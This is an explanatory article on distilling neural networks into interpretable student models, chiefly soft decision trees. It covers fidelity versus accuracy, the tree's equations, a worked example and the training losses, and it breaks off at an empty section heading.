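# Soft decision trees and other interpretable student models for explaining neural networks

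## Student models and what they can explain

A student model is a simple machine-learning model trained to reproduce the outputs of a more complicated one, the teacher, which is usually a neural network. If the student has a form that people can follow, such as a short series of yes-or-no tests or a sum of a few curves, reading it may reveal something about a network that nobody can read directly. Researchers also call such a student a surrogate. Whether people can read a student is a separate question from whether what they read is true of the network.

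A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another, such as a probability for each of the ten digits the image might show. The network has hidden layers of units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule to the total. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer. All of this arithmetic can be inspected, but it is hard to say what any one unit contributes to the answer.

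In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) explain why a network's hidden units are hard to interpret. People can understand what activates a unit in the first hidden layer, because its inputs are pixels, and how a unit in the last hidden layer affects the output. In the layers between, neither the causes nor the effects of a unit's activity are meaningful to a person. The units in a layer also act jointly. If a unit in the next layer responds only when units A and B are both active, then A affects whether it responds only when B is active. A real layer may hold hundreds of units that depend on each other like this. A network also relies on very many weak regularities in its training data, and nothing inside it separates the real ones from accidents of the sample. Frosst and Hinton thought it wise to stop trying to understand a network's decisions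 through its individual hidden units, and instead trained a decision tree on its outputs.

### Models that a person can read

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, starting at the root and ending at a leaf, which holds the prediction. In a hard decision tree, each test sends the input down exactly one branch. A tree for heart disease might test whether the patient is over 60, then whether blood pressure exceeds some value, and end at a leaf marked "high risk". These two tests and their results explain the prediction. In a soft decision tree, the splits are probabilistic, so an input goes partly down each branch (Shamir, 2025, *Soft Decision Tree classifier*). In both kinds of tree, a test near the bottom is fitted to only a small fraction of the training data, so it tends to fit noise in that fraction.

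An additive model has no branches. It starts from a constant and adds a separate contribution for each input feature:

$$\hat{F}(x) = h_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots + h_p(x_p)$$

Here $x_1$ might be the hour of the day and $x_2$ the temperature, in a model that predicts how many people will rent a bicycle. Each function $h_i$ is a curve that one can plot, called a feature shape. If every curve is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear one. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, also allow terms that take two or three features at once. These terms capture interactions, such as rain deterring weekend riders more than commuters, but they make the model harder to read, because a reader must study surfaces as well as curves.

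Trees and linear models both become hard to read as they grow. A full tree with ten levels of tests contains 1,023 tests, and nobody will read through a linear model's 50,000 weights. Researchers are therefore interested in sparsity, which means having few non-zero weights, few nodes or few features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) finds no universal agreement on what makes a model interpretable, only a general view that trees, rules and regression models are comprehensible when they have few parameters. Researchers use size as a proxy for ease of reading largely because they can count it.

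### Distillation and soft targets

Distillation means training the student on the teacher's outputs, alone or mixed with the true labels. The term comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). A soft target, which is the teacher's full set of class probabilities for an input, contains much more information than a true label, which gives only one class. In the paper's example, a network may assign only a tiny probability to a picture of a BMW being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one it assigns to carrot. These ratios show which things the network treats as similar, and a student can learn from them.

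One of their experiments on handwritten digits shows how much information these small probabilities hold. They removed every 3 from the data used to train a student network. The student then misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias towards answering "3" was far too low. After they raised that bias, it misclassified 14. They chose the size of the correction using the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but the student must still have learned the shape of a 3 from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. In the same series, a small network made 146 test errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match the soft targets of a larger network, which made 67.

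The small student network had two hidden layers of 800 units each, and it was no easier to read than its teacher. Distillation trains a student to reproduce its teacher's behaviour, so the student will be readable only if it is a type of model that people can interpret.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the true labels, and fidelity is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's. For classifiers, both are usually given as the percentage of test cases that match. For models that predict a quantity, researchers often use $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the model reproduces. The target is the true values for accuracy and the teacher's predictions for fidelity.

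Suppose a network labels eight of ten test images correctly. A student that repeats all the network's labels, including the two mistakes, has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 80%. A second student that labels all ten images correctly has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 80%. The second student is a better classifier but describes the network less well, because it doesn't reproduce the two mistakes, which someone looking for the network's faults would most want to understand.

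The gap also appears in real data. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes trees extracted from networks that recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The networks were right on 90.6% of test cases and the trees on 87.6%, but trees and networks agreed on only 85.7%. Because the task has two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. This implies that the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.6% of cases, and that the network was right and the tree wrong on about 8.7%. The tree therefore gave a fairly good account of promoters and a slightly poorer account of the network. In the paper's other three tasks, fidelity was higher than accuracy.

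A student can reproduce a network's predictions closely and still be less accurate than the network. In *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025), a linear student reproduced 92% of the variation in a network's predictions of medical insurance costs. Against the actual costs, the student's $R^2$ was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a plain linear model fitted directly to the data. The network's advantage over a linear model lay in the 8% of variation that the student missed. This result comes from one small network on one dataset, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

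A student can also have high fidelity simply because both it and the network are accurate. Two models that are each right on 95% of cases must agree on at least 90% of them, even if they were trained independently. Measuring fidelity on the test cases that the network gets wrong is a stricter test, because agreement there cannot come from both models being right. *NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts lists of rules from networks, reports fidelity on those cases separately because people often use explanations to debug a model and understand its errors.

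Fidelity and sparsity usually pull against each other, and Vidal and Ferry write the task of building a student as a compromise between them:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$$

The teacher is $h$, and $g$ is a student from a readable family $\mathcal{G}$, such as small trees. $L$ measures how far the student's outputs differ from the teacher's, $R$ measures the student's size, and $\lambda$ sets how much mismatch the designer will accept for a smaller model. This formula doesn't include the true labels, so a designer who also wants accuracy has to add them.

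### Replacing a network and describing one

People build readable student models for two purposes, which the literature does not always distinguish. Frosst and Hinton build theirs to replace the network. After training, they use only the tree to make predictions, accepting that it may perform slightly worse in return for decisions they can explain. Because the tree makes each decision, the tests along the path taken through it are the actual reason for that decision. Fidelity to the network hardly matters for this purpose. The tree has to be accurate and readable, and the network is a means of training it well.

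Tan and colleagues use distillation to describe the network itself. Fidelity is therefore essential, because the explanation leaves out any behaviour the student fails to reproduce. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) uses a second model, which works from measurable features of the text, to describe a language model that grades essays. The second model's $R^2$ against the grader's scores ran from 0.81 to 0.95. This leaves between 5% and 19% of the variation in scores unexplained, and a pupil whose mark depended on that remainder would learn nothing from the explanation.

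Student models also differ in how much of the teacher's behaviour they describe. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes local students, which approximate the teacher around a single example, from global students, which are fitted to it across all the training data. The best-known local method is LIME, which fits a small linear model to the teacher's behaviour near one input. The teacher is easier to approximate locally, because a complicated function is often nearly linear over a short distance, but each local student describes only the region around its own example. A global student describes the teacher as a whole, but *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) notes that it may smooth over regions where the teacher behaves in distinct ways. Frosst and Hinton's soft trees and Tan and colleagues' additive models are global.

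Students also differ in what they have to match. Most match only the teacher's input-output behaviour, so the designer needs access only to the network's outputs. Craven and Shavlik point out that their method would work equally well on an opaque model that is not a neural network. Other students use the network's internal activations. The survey *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) describes one by Zhang and colleagues that shows how much each filter (a unit that responds to a particular visual pattern) in an image network contributes to a prediction.

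A student that matches only the network's outputs may agree with it everywhere and still compute its answers differently. For example, $x^2 - 1$ and $(x-1)(x+1)$ are equal for every $x$, though one squares and subtracts while the other multiplies a difference by a sum. Frosst and Hinton say that their tree mimics the network's function but "works in a completely different way". So a student tree that tests age at its root is no evidence that the network processes age first, or that it uses anything like a sequence of tests. A high-fidelity tree does support claims about behaviour, for example that the network's estimate of risk rises sharply for patients past 60, at least for inputs like those used to compare the two.

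Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* describes training networks with a single non-linear hidden layer to mimic a group of nine deep networks on a speech-recognition task. The shallow student had an error rate of 21.6%, slightly lower than the 21.9% of a network with three hidden layers and about as many parameters. A shallow network of similar size trained on the original labels had an error rate of 23.1%. Equal error rates do not prove that two networks agree case by case, but the result shows that performance reveals little about the structure that produces it.

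Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) sensibly conclude in *Explainable Deep Learning* that a distilled model gives no deep insight into the network's internal representations, and that its explanation is best taken as a hypothesis about why the network assigned a label. Some researchers want more than a hypothesis. In *Joint learning of interpretation and distillation*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) ask whether a student should make predictions similar to its teacher's for similar reasons, and they train the student partly to imitate the teacher's explanations.

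### From tree extraction to soft trees

Interpretable student models predate the term "distillation". In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik treated extracting a tree from a network as a learning problem, with the network as an oracle that can label any input. Their algorithm, TREPAN, could therefore generate new examples for the lower parts of the tree, where ordinary tree-building runs short of data. It considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test, and it always expanded the node where the most inputs arrived and the tree agreed least with the network. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 internal nodes to keep them readable. On all four of their tasks, these trees were more accurate than trees that two standard algorithms grew from the original data, although the difference on the promoter task was not statistically significant. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black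 Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) adds statistical guarantees to this approach and applies it to gender bias in language models.

A separate line of work aimed to make models smaller and faster. The best classifiers of the 2000s were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of models, too large to store on a small device and too slow to run at scale. In *Model compression*, Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) trained small, fast models to imitate these ensembles, using the ensembles' scores on unlabelled data as labels, usually with little loss in performance. Hinton and colleagues built on this in 2015, also to make models easier to deploy, and proposed treating a model's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, independent of any particular set of weights. On this view, the student can take any form, including one that people can read, but it doesn't show the network's inner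 workings because it learns only the mapping. In 2017, Frosst and Hinton applied the idea to a tree with probabilistic branches, a form they chose because it makes distillation from a network easy.

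## How a soft decision tree makes a prediction

Frosst and Hinton's soft decision tree has a depth fixed before training, and every path from the root to a leaf passes through that many tests, called inner nodes. Their tree for handwritten digits has depth 8, which gives it 255 inner nodes and 256 leaves.

### Nodes, paths and leaves

An inner node has one learned weight for each input feature, plus a learned constant called the bias. Its score for an input is the weighted sum of the features plus the bias. The sigmoid function, $\sigma$, turns this score into a probability of taking the right branch:

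$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(w_i \cdot x + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and bias of node $i$, and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, which controls how sharp the decision is. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a large positive score gives nearly 1, and a large negative score gives nearly 0. The left branch gets the remaining probability, $1 - p_i(x)$.

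The path probability of a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the way to it:

$$P^{\ell}(x) = \prod_{i \in R_\ell} p_i(x) \prod_{i \in L_\ell} \big(1 - p_i(x)\big)$$

$R_\ell$ contains the nodes where the path to leaf $\ell$ turns right, and $L_\ell$ contains those where it turns left. The two branch probabilities at every node add up to 1, so the path probabilities of all the leaves also add up to 1.

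Each leaf stores one learned number $\phi^\ell_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function converts these numbers into class probabilities:

$$Q^{\ell}_k = \frac{\exp(\phi^{\ell}_k)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(\phi^{\ell}_{k'})}$$

The input does not appear in this formula, so a leaf gives the same class probabilities for every input. The input affects only how much weight each leaf gets. Frosst and Hinton call the model a "hierarchical mixture of bigots" because each leaf gives the same answer whatever the evidence. The name plays on the hierarchical mixture of experts, an older design in which each leaf holds a small model that computes its own answer from the input. Fixed answers also make the soft decision tree easier to read than the older design, since nobody has to study a separate model at the end of each path.

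### A worked example

This example uses a tree of depth 2 with two input features and two classes, A and B. The root has weights (2, 0) and bias −1. Its left child has weights (0, −2) and bias 0, and its right child has weights (0, 4) and bias −1. The input is (1, 0.5), and the inverse temperature is 1.

The root's score is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 − 1 = 1. Since $\sigma(1)$ is 0.731, the input goes right with probability 0.731 and left with probability 0.269. The left child's score is −2 × 0.5 = −1, which gives a probability of 0.269 for its right branch. The right child's score is 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1, which gives 0.731. Multiplying along each path produces these figures, shown with the result of the same calculation at an inverse temperature of 5:

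| Path to leaf | Probability of class A at leaf | Path probability, β = 1 | Path probability, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.9 | 0.197 | 0.007 |
| left, right | 0.6 | 0.072 | less than 0.001 |
| right, left | 0.3 | 0.197 | 0.007 |
| right, right | 0.1 | 0.534 | 0.987 |

The inverse temperature multiplies every score before the sigmoid, so at 5 the root's score of 1 becomes 5, and $\sigma(5)$ is 0.993. Raising it doesn't move the point where the two branches are equally likely, which for the root is where the first feature equals 0.5, but it narrows the range around that point in which both branches have a substantial probability. At an inverse temperature of 1, the probability of going right climbs from 10% to 90% as the first feature rises from −0.6 to 1.6. At 5, it does so between 0.28 and 0.72. In *Backpropagation in Decision Trees for Regression*, Medina-Chico, Suárez and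 Lutsko (2001) call this range a splitting band and note that a hard split is the limiting case in which the band has no width. Designers use this limit when they convert a soft tree into a hard one.

Multiplying a node's weights and bias by 5 would have the same effect, so a node can also become sharper during training because its weights grow. Frosst and Hinton added the inverse temperature to avoid very soft decisions. Soft decisions matter more in deep trees because path probabilities are products. At depth 8, a leaf's path probability is about 0.08 if each branch on the path has probability 0.731, and about 0.95 if each has probability 0.993.

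### Two ways to read out a prediction

The tree now has a probability for each leaf and a class distribution at each leaf, and there are two common ways to combine them. One is to average the leaf distributions, weighted by their path probabilities:

$$\hat{y}_k(x) = \sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(x)\, Q^{\ell}_k$$

In the example, at an inverse temperature of 1, the average gives class A a probability of 0.33. The other method uses only the distribution at the most probable leaf, which gives 0.10. At an inverse temperature of 5, the average falls to about 0.11, so the two methods give nearly the same probability.

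The average depends on every node in the tree, so explaining why it came to 0.33 requires mentioning the left child, even though the input mostly went right. In a tree of depth 8, a full explanation of one averaged prediction would cover 255 sets of weights, while the path to a single leaf has eight. Frosst and Hinton found that averaging was marginally more accurate on test data, but they chose the most probable leaf as their model's output because the tests along its path can serve as the explanation. *Variational Boosted Soft Trees* (2023) describes this choice as a way to avoid the extra computation that prediction requires in larger trees, but Frosst and Hinton give the length of the explanation as their reason.

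The two read-outs can disagree about the class as well as the probability. Suppose the last leaf in the example gave class A a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.1. The most probable leaf would then favour class B, but the average would give class A 0.52 because the other leaves favour A. If a system predicts with the average but shows its users only the most probable path, the explanation can support a different class from the one predicted. This cannot happen if the system also predicts from that path, as Frosst and Hinton's does.

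Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, measured how often the read-outs disagree. Their tree sorts photographs of birds into 200 species, and each node tests how closely some part of the photograph resembles a learned image patch. Averaging over the leaves was right on 82.20% of test images, and using the most probable leaf was right on 82.19%. The two gave the same species for 99.9% of images, and the path to the most probable leaf had about eight tests on average. This is encouraging, but the tree's leaves made agreement more likely. After training, most leaves either strongly favoured one species or were almost uniform, and the researchers pruned the uniform ones. A tree with many undecided leaves and soft nodes could behave more like the worked example.

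Nauta and colleagues also tried a greedy read-out, which starts at the root and takes the likelier branch at each node. It agreed with the average slightly less often, on 98.7% of images, and was right on 82.07%. The greedy path does not always end at the most probable leaf. If an input goes right at the root with probability 0.55 and the right child then splits 0.6 to 0.4, the greedy path ends at a leaf with a path probability of 0.33. If the left child splits 0.9 to 0.1, one of its leaves has a path probability of 0.405. The greedy path must end at the most probable leaf when that leaf's path probability is above 0.5, because every branch leading to it is then the likelier one. When no leaf is above 0.5, the tests along the most probable path don't fully explain why that leaf is the most probable, since a leaf elsewhere could have had a higher probability.

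Using only the most probable leaf also makes the output jump, while the average over all leaves changes smoothly. In the example, if the second feature falls gradually from 0.5, the most probable leaf switches when the feature passes 0.25, and the probability of class A jumps from 0.10 to 0.30.

Speed is another reason to avoid averaging over all the leaves, because each extra level doubles their number. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026), on low-power hardware that forecasts low blood sugar, approximates the average by sampling. The method sends the input on a random walk down the tree, choosing each branch according to its probability, and uses the leaf where the walk ends. In the worked example, about 53% of walks would end at the last leaf, and the mean over many walks would approach 0.33.

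Soft trees differ in what they average. In *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, Yang (2026) averages the leaves' raw class scores, the equivalent of $\phi$, and then applies the softmax. In the worked example, this would give class A a probability of 0.29 instead of 0.33.

Marton (2026) points out in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that choosing the most probable leaf improves interpretability only for individual cases. The short path to that leaf makes one prediction easier to understand, but understanding how the tree treats all inputs still requires studying every node.

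### Reading a single node

A path of eight tests is a useful explanation only if people can understand each test. Since a node has one weight per input feature, the usual approach is to draw the weights. For images, the weights can be arranged in the same grid as the pixels and shown as a picture, often called a filter, with brightness or colour marking positive and negative values. Ink on a pixel makes the right branch more likely if the pixel's weight is positive and the left branch more likely if it is negative. This direction is a convention, and in Yang's trees a high score sends the input left. For features such as age and blood pressure, a bar chart can show the weights.

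Frosst and Hinton drew a tree of depth 4 trained on handwritten digits, and labelled each branch with the digits that were still likely below it. The labels help a great deal because they show what each filter has to distinguish. At the rightmost inner node, only 3 and 8 remain. Its filter responds to ink in the two places where a 3 would have to be closed up to make an 8, which is roughly what a person would look for. Frosst and Hinton also trained a tree to predict the winner of Connect 4 from the position on the board. The filter at its root separates games in which the players have placed pieces at the edges from games played in the centre. Frosst and Hinton chose both examples, and other filters may be harder to describe. Nauta and colleagues found that the meaning of image patches near the root of their bird tree was sometimes less clear than that of patches near the leaves, probably,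 they thought, because one patch there has to divide the data into only two groups.

Drawings of weights can also mislead, because the size of a weight depends on the units of its feature. For example, if a height in metres has a weight of 2, the same height in centimetres needs a weight of 0.02 to produce the same decision, and its bar becomes 100 times shorter. Yang therefore puts all the features in a dataset on a comparable scale before training and warns that interpreting the weights depends on this scaling. A weight has no effect on a prediction if its feature is zero for that input, so plotting each weight multiplied by its feature's value is a better way to explain a single prediction.

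The larger difficulty is that a node can use every feature at once. A conventional tree has axis-aligned splits, each of which compares one feature with a threshold, such as "age is over 60". A soft tree normally has oblique splits, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. In the worked example, each node has only one non-zero weight, so the tests are easy to state. The root gives the right branch the higher probability when the first feature is above 0.5, and the right child does the same when the second feature is above 0.25. If the root's weights were (2, 2), its boundary would be the sloping line where the two features add up to 0.5. A high value of one feature could then make up for a low value of the other, so neither would have its own threshold.

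An axis-aligned tree can only approximate a sloping boundary with a staircase of many splits, so oblique splits can make a tree smaller, but each split is harder to understand. Yang found that in ordinary soft trees trained on 64-pixel digit images, the average node spread its weight about as widely as if it used 45 pixels equally. A picture can show 45 pixels together because they form shapes, but a bar chart of 45 unrelated medical measurements would be much harder to understand.

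### Where the design comes from

Soft trees are much older than distillation. *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1993), a memo that became a journal article in 1994, describes the model that Frosst and Hinton's joke refers to. It uses soft splits to ease the shortage of training data in a tree's smaller regions. An example can belong to several regions at once, so each region also learns from data just outside it. The inner nodes are gates that compute branch probabilities from weighted sums of the features, and with two branches a gate reduces to the sigmoid used above. The leaves are linear models, and the gates blend their outputs on the way up to the root.

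Suárez and Lutsko (1999), in *Globally optimal fuzzy decision trees for classification and regression*, first grew an ordinary hard tree with CART, a standard algorithm that chooses splits one at a time. They then replaced its hard tests with partial membership and adjusted the splits together, using a rule similar to the one that trains neural networks. They described the result as easily interpretable, but two years later, in a paper with Medina-Chico, they accepted that some interpretability is lost because no single leaf is responsible for a prediction.

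*Soft Decision Trees* (İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın, 2012) describes a tree that uses sigmoid gates and constant leaves, and averages over all the leaves to make a prediction. The tree grows during training, replacing a leaf with a new split only if this reduces the error on held-out data. *Variational Boosted Soft Trees* credits İrsoy and colleagues with introducing soft decision trees, while *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) counts Suárez and Lutsko's tree as one of the first of this type. İrsoy and colleagues regard the hierarchical mixture of experts as a soft decision tree with a fixed structure.

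They compared soft and hard trees on ten regression and ten classification datasets. In regression, the soft trees had 3 to 15 nodes and the hard trees 18 to 202, and the soft trees had significantly lower error on six datasets and tied on the other four. In classification, the soft trees did better on three datasets and the hard trees on two, and they tied on five. The soft trees were again mostly smaller, but softness may not be the main reason, because hard trees with oblique splits were significantly smaller than the soft trees on seven of the ten classification datasets. Part of that advantage may come from pruning, since only the hard oblique trees were pruned after they were grown.

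Frosst and Hinton's tree has constant leaves, like the tree of İrsoy and colleagues, and a structure fixed in advance, like that of Jordan and Jacobs. Because its output varies smoothly with every weight, bias and leaf value, gradient descent can adjust all of them at once to match a neural network's soft targets.

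## How a trained network teaches the tree

Frosst and Hinton fix the depth of the tree, then label each training example with a mixture of its true label and the network's class probabilities. They train the tree by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight, bias and leaf value would change the loss, a measure of the tree's error, and then adjusts each number slightly to reduce the loss. They repeat this on small batches, going through the training data many times. The root of a soft tree can keep changing after the nodes below it have begun to specialise, whereas CART never revisits a split when it grows a hard tree.

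### What the targets contain

The target for each example is a weighted average:

$$T = m\,y + (1-m)\,t$$

Here $y$ is the true label, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, $t$ is the network's probabilities, and $m$ is the weight given to the true label. If the network gives an image of a 3 a probability of 0.7 for "3" and 0.3 for "8", an equal mixture gives 0.85 and 0.15. Frosst and Hinton do not state their value of $m$. *Rectified Decision Trees* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula for hard trees, and includes the true label because the network's probabilities may be wrong. This correction helps a student that will replace the network, but it makes a student meant to describe the network less faithful, because it pulls the student away from mistakes it should reproduce.

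Soft targets are most useful near the bottom of the tree, where data is scarce. MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. If a tree of depth 8 split them evenly, each of the 128 nodes on its lowest level would get about 470 images, fewer than the node has weights. Suppose one of these nodes has to separate 3s from 8s. The true labels only divide its images into two groups, while the soft targets also show which 3s look almost like 8s, and so roughly where the boundary should run.

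Li and colleagues make a related argument. An algorithm that grows a hard tree compares possible splits by the proportions of each class on either side. With true labels, in a group of five examples from two classes, the proportion in one class can take only six values, from 0/5 to 5/5, so many splits look equally good. An average of soft labels can take any value between 0 and 1, which allows finer comparisons, but these help only if the teacher's probabilities are roughly right.

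*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) shows how much a student can learn from a teacher's soft labels. The researchers gave random points in a plane random labels from 20 classes, and trained a network until it had memorised all of them. They then trained student networks on 60% of the points and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was about 6% for students trained on the class labels, close to the 5% expected from guessing, and about 66% for students trained on the teacher's soft labels. Since the class labels were random, the students could have learned about the remaining points only from the teacher's probabilities. A small tree could not reproduce such an irregular function nearly as well as these neural networks did.

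A network is often almost certain about its training examples, and its probabilities then add little to the true labels. One remedy is to divide the network's scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. For two classes with scores of 10 and 4, the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.002 at a temperature of 1, and 0.82 and 0.18 at a temperature of 4. This temperature applies to the teacher's outputs and is separate from the inverse temperature in the tree's nodes.

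Another remedy is to label each example with a teacher that did not train on it. Li and colleagues divide the data into five parts, train a teacher on four, use it to label the fifth, and repeat until every part has labels. They do this for five different divisions and average the results. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) requires such labelling for teachers that read labelled examples as part of their input, because the labels can otherwise leak into their predictions. This method makes the student less useful for explanation, because it learns an average of several teachers' soft labels and does not describe any single network.

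Frosst and Hinton point out that the teacher can also label a large collection of unlabelled data, giving the tree's lower nodes far more examples to learn from. Where no such data exists, they suggest producing inputs with a generative model trained to imitate the training data. They report no experiments with either approach. The idea goes back to the 1990s, when TREPAN queried its network about new examples. In the same decade, Breiman and Shang used an ensemble of trees to generate extra samples for a single tree, according to an earlier version of *Rectified Decision Trees* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2019). The new inputs need to resemble real ones, since otherwise the tree uses its few splits on cases that never occur.

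### The loss at each leaf

Frosst and Hinton compare each leaf with the target separately. The measure is cross-entropy, which is large when a leaf gives a low probability to a class that has a high probability in the target. The loss for one input is the average of the leaves' cross-entropies, weighted by path probability:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^{\ell}_k$$

Equation 3 in their paper has an extra logarithm around the whole sum:

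$$L(x) = -\log\Big(\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^{\ell}_k\Big)$$

The outer logarithm must be a misprint. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the quantity in the large brackets is negative or zero and has no real logarithm. The sentence that introduces the equation also describes it without the outer logarithm.

In the worked example, with two classes and an inverse temperature of 1, suppose the target gives class A a probability of 0.2. With natural logarithms, the loss is made up as follows:

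| Path to leaf | Path probability | Probability of class A at leaf | Cross-entropy with target | Contribution to loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.197 | 0.9 | 1.86 | 0.37 |
| left, right | 0.072 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| right, left | 0.197 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| right, right | 0.534 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

The total is 0.82. A different loss would first average the leaves' predictions, which gives class A a probability of 0.33, and then compare this average with the target. That loss is 0.54, close to the minimum of 0.50 for a perfect match.

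The gap follows from Jensen's inequality. The function $-\log$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, and a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. Applying this to each class gives

$$-\sum_k T_k \log \sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(x)\, Q^{\ell}_k \;\le\; -\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^{\ell}_k$$

The two sides are equal when all the leaves agree or when one leaf has all the path probability. At an inverse temperature of 5, the last leaf has a path probability of 0.987, and the two sides are 0.54 and 0.55.

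The two losses train the leaves differently. The average of 0.33 is above the target of 0.2, so the loss on the average lowers the probability of class A at every leaf, including the last, where it is already too low at 0.1. Frosst and Hinton's loss moves each leaf's probability towards 0.2 separately, raising the last and lowering the other three. With this loss, one leaf cannot offset another's errors, so each has to predict well for the inputs that reach it, which suits a tree that predicts from its most probable leaf alone.

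The reasoning is much older than the soft decision tree. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), including Hinton, found that comparing a blend of several small networks with the target tends to produce solutions that use many of the networks for each case. To make the networks specialise, they compared each one with the target separately. In his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts*, Hinton asks whether one really wants to move a predictor away from the target to compensate for the others.

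The misprint may come from a third loss, which gave Jacobs and colleagues better results. This loss also takes the logarithm of a weighted sum, but each term is the exponential of a negated error and is therefore positive. Frosst and Hinton may have kept the outer logarithm from this formula but left out the exponential. Restoring the exponential would give a valid loss, equal to 0.72 in the worked example.

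The loss also trains the inner nodes. In the example, the average cross-entropy is 0.54 for the leaves on the root's right and 1.59 for those on its left, so gradient descent makes the root more likely to send this input right. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature. With a step size of 0.1, the root's weights go from (2, 0) to about (2.02, 0.01) and its bias from −1 to about −0.98. The second feature, which had no effect on the root before, now has a small one. Over thousands of steps, a node can acquire a nonzero weight for almost every feature, which is one reason the tests in soft trees are hard to read.

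Other soft trees do use the loss on the combined prediction. Yang combines the leaves' raw scores and trains on true labels with this loss. *End-to-end Learning of Deterministic Decision Trees* (2017) shows that as the splits become steeper, the loss on the average prediction approaches a weighted sum of the leaves' entropies, which measure how mixed the classes in each leaf are. Algorithms for hard trees commonly choose each split to reduce this sum, so training a steep soft tree resembles applying their criterion to all the splits at once.

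### Keeping both branches in use

Soft trees can get stuck during training. If a node sends nearly every input to the same side, its sigmoid is almost flat, so small changes to its weights have almost no effect on the loss. The effect is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of going right. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. The branches on the side that receives few inputs also learn almost nothing, because their path probabilities are close to zero. Frosst and Hinton found that their trees tended to stop improving in this state. Jacobs and colleagues saw something similar in their mixtures of four or eight small networks, where all but two or three networks ended up contributing effectively nothing to any prediction.

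Frosst and Hinton therefore add a penalty for unbalanced nodes. For each node $i$, they calculate the average probability of going right, weighted by the probability $P^i(x)$ that each input reaches the node:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_x P^i(x)\, p_i(x)}{\sum_x P^i(x)}$$

The penalty is the cross-entropy between an even split and this average, summed over the inner nodes:

$$C = -\lambda \sum_i \big(0.5 \log \alpha_i + 0.5 \log(1-\alpha_i)\big)$$

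The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. With $\lambda$ equal to 1, a node contributes 0.69 if its average is 0.5, 1.20 if it is 0.9 and 2.31 if it is 0.99. The penalty applies to the average over many inputs, so a node can send half of them firmly left and half firmly right without raising the penalty. Sending every input half each way gives the same average, so the penalty does not make decisions sharper.

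An even split is a reasonable aim near the root but a poor one lower down. A node just above the leaves may receive images of only two digits, and if nine in ten are 3s, an even split would send many of the 3s to the wrong side. Frosst and Hinton got better accuracy when they made the penalty for uneven splits proportional to $2^{-d}$, where $d$ is the node's depth. Counting the root as depth 0, the lowest tests in a tree of depth 8 have 1/128 of the root's penalty.

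The average $\alpha_i$ is also hard to estimate at these nodes. In a batch of 64 images, a node at depth 7 receives the equivalent of half an image on average. Frosst and Hinton replace the batch average with a running average over recent batches, and the number of batches it covers grows exponentially with depth. They report much better test accuracy with both the weaker penalty and the longer averages.

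Bertsimas, Everest and colleagues also found, in *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024), that inputs gathered in a few leaves, so they added a penalty for using the leaves unevenly. But this spread each input over several leaves, so they added a second penalty to concentrate each input in fewer leaves. The second penalty improved both readability and accuracy in predicting intensive care deaths from hospital records. For trees of depth 8, it raised the average AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived, from 71.6% to 73.3%.

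### Results from 2017 and later attempts

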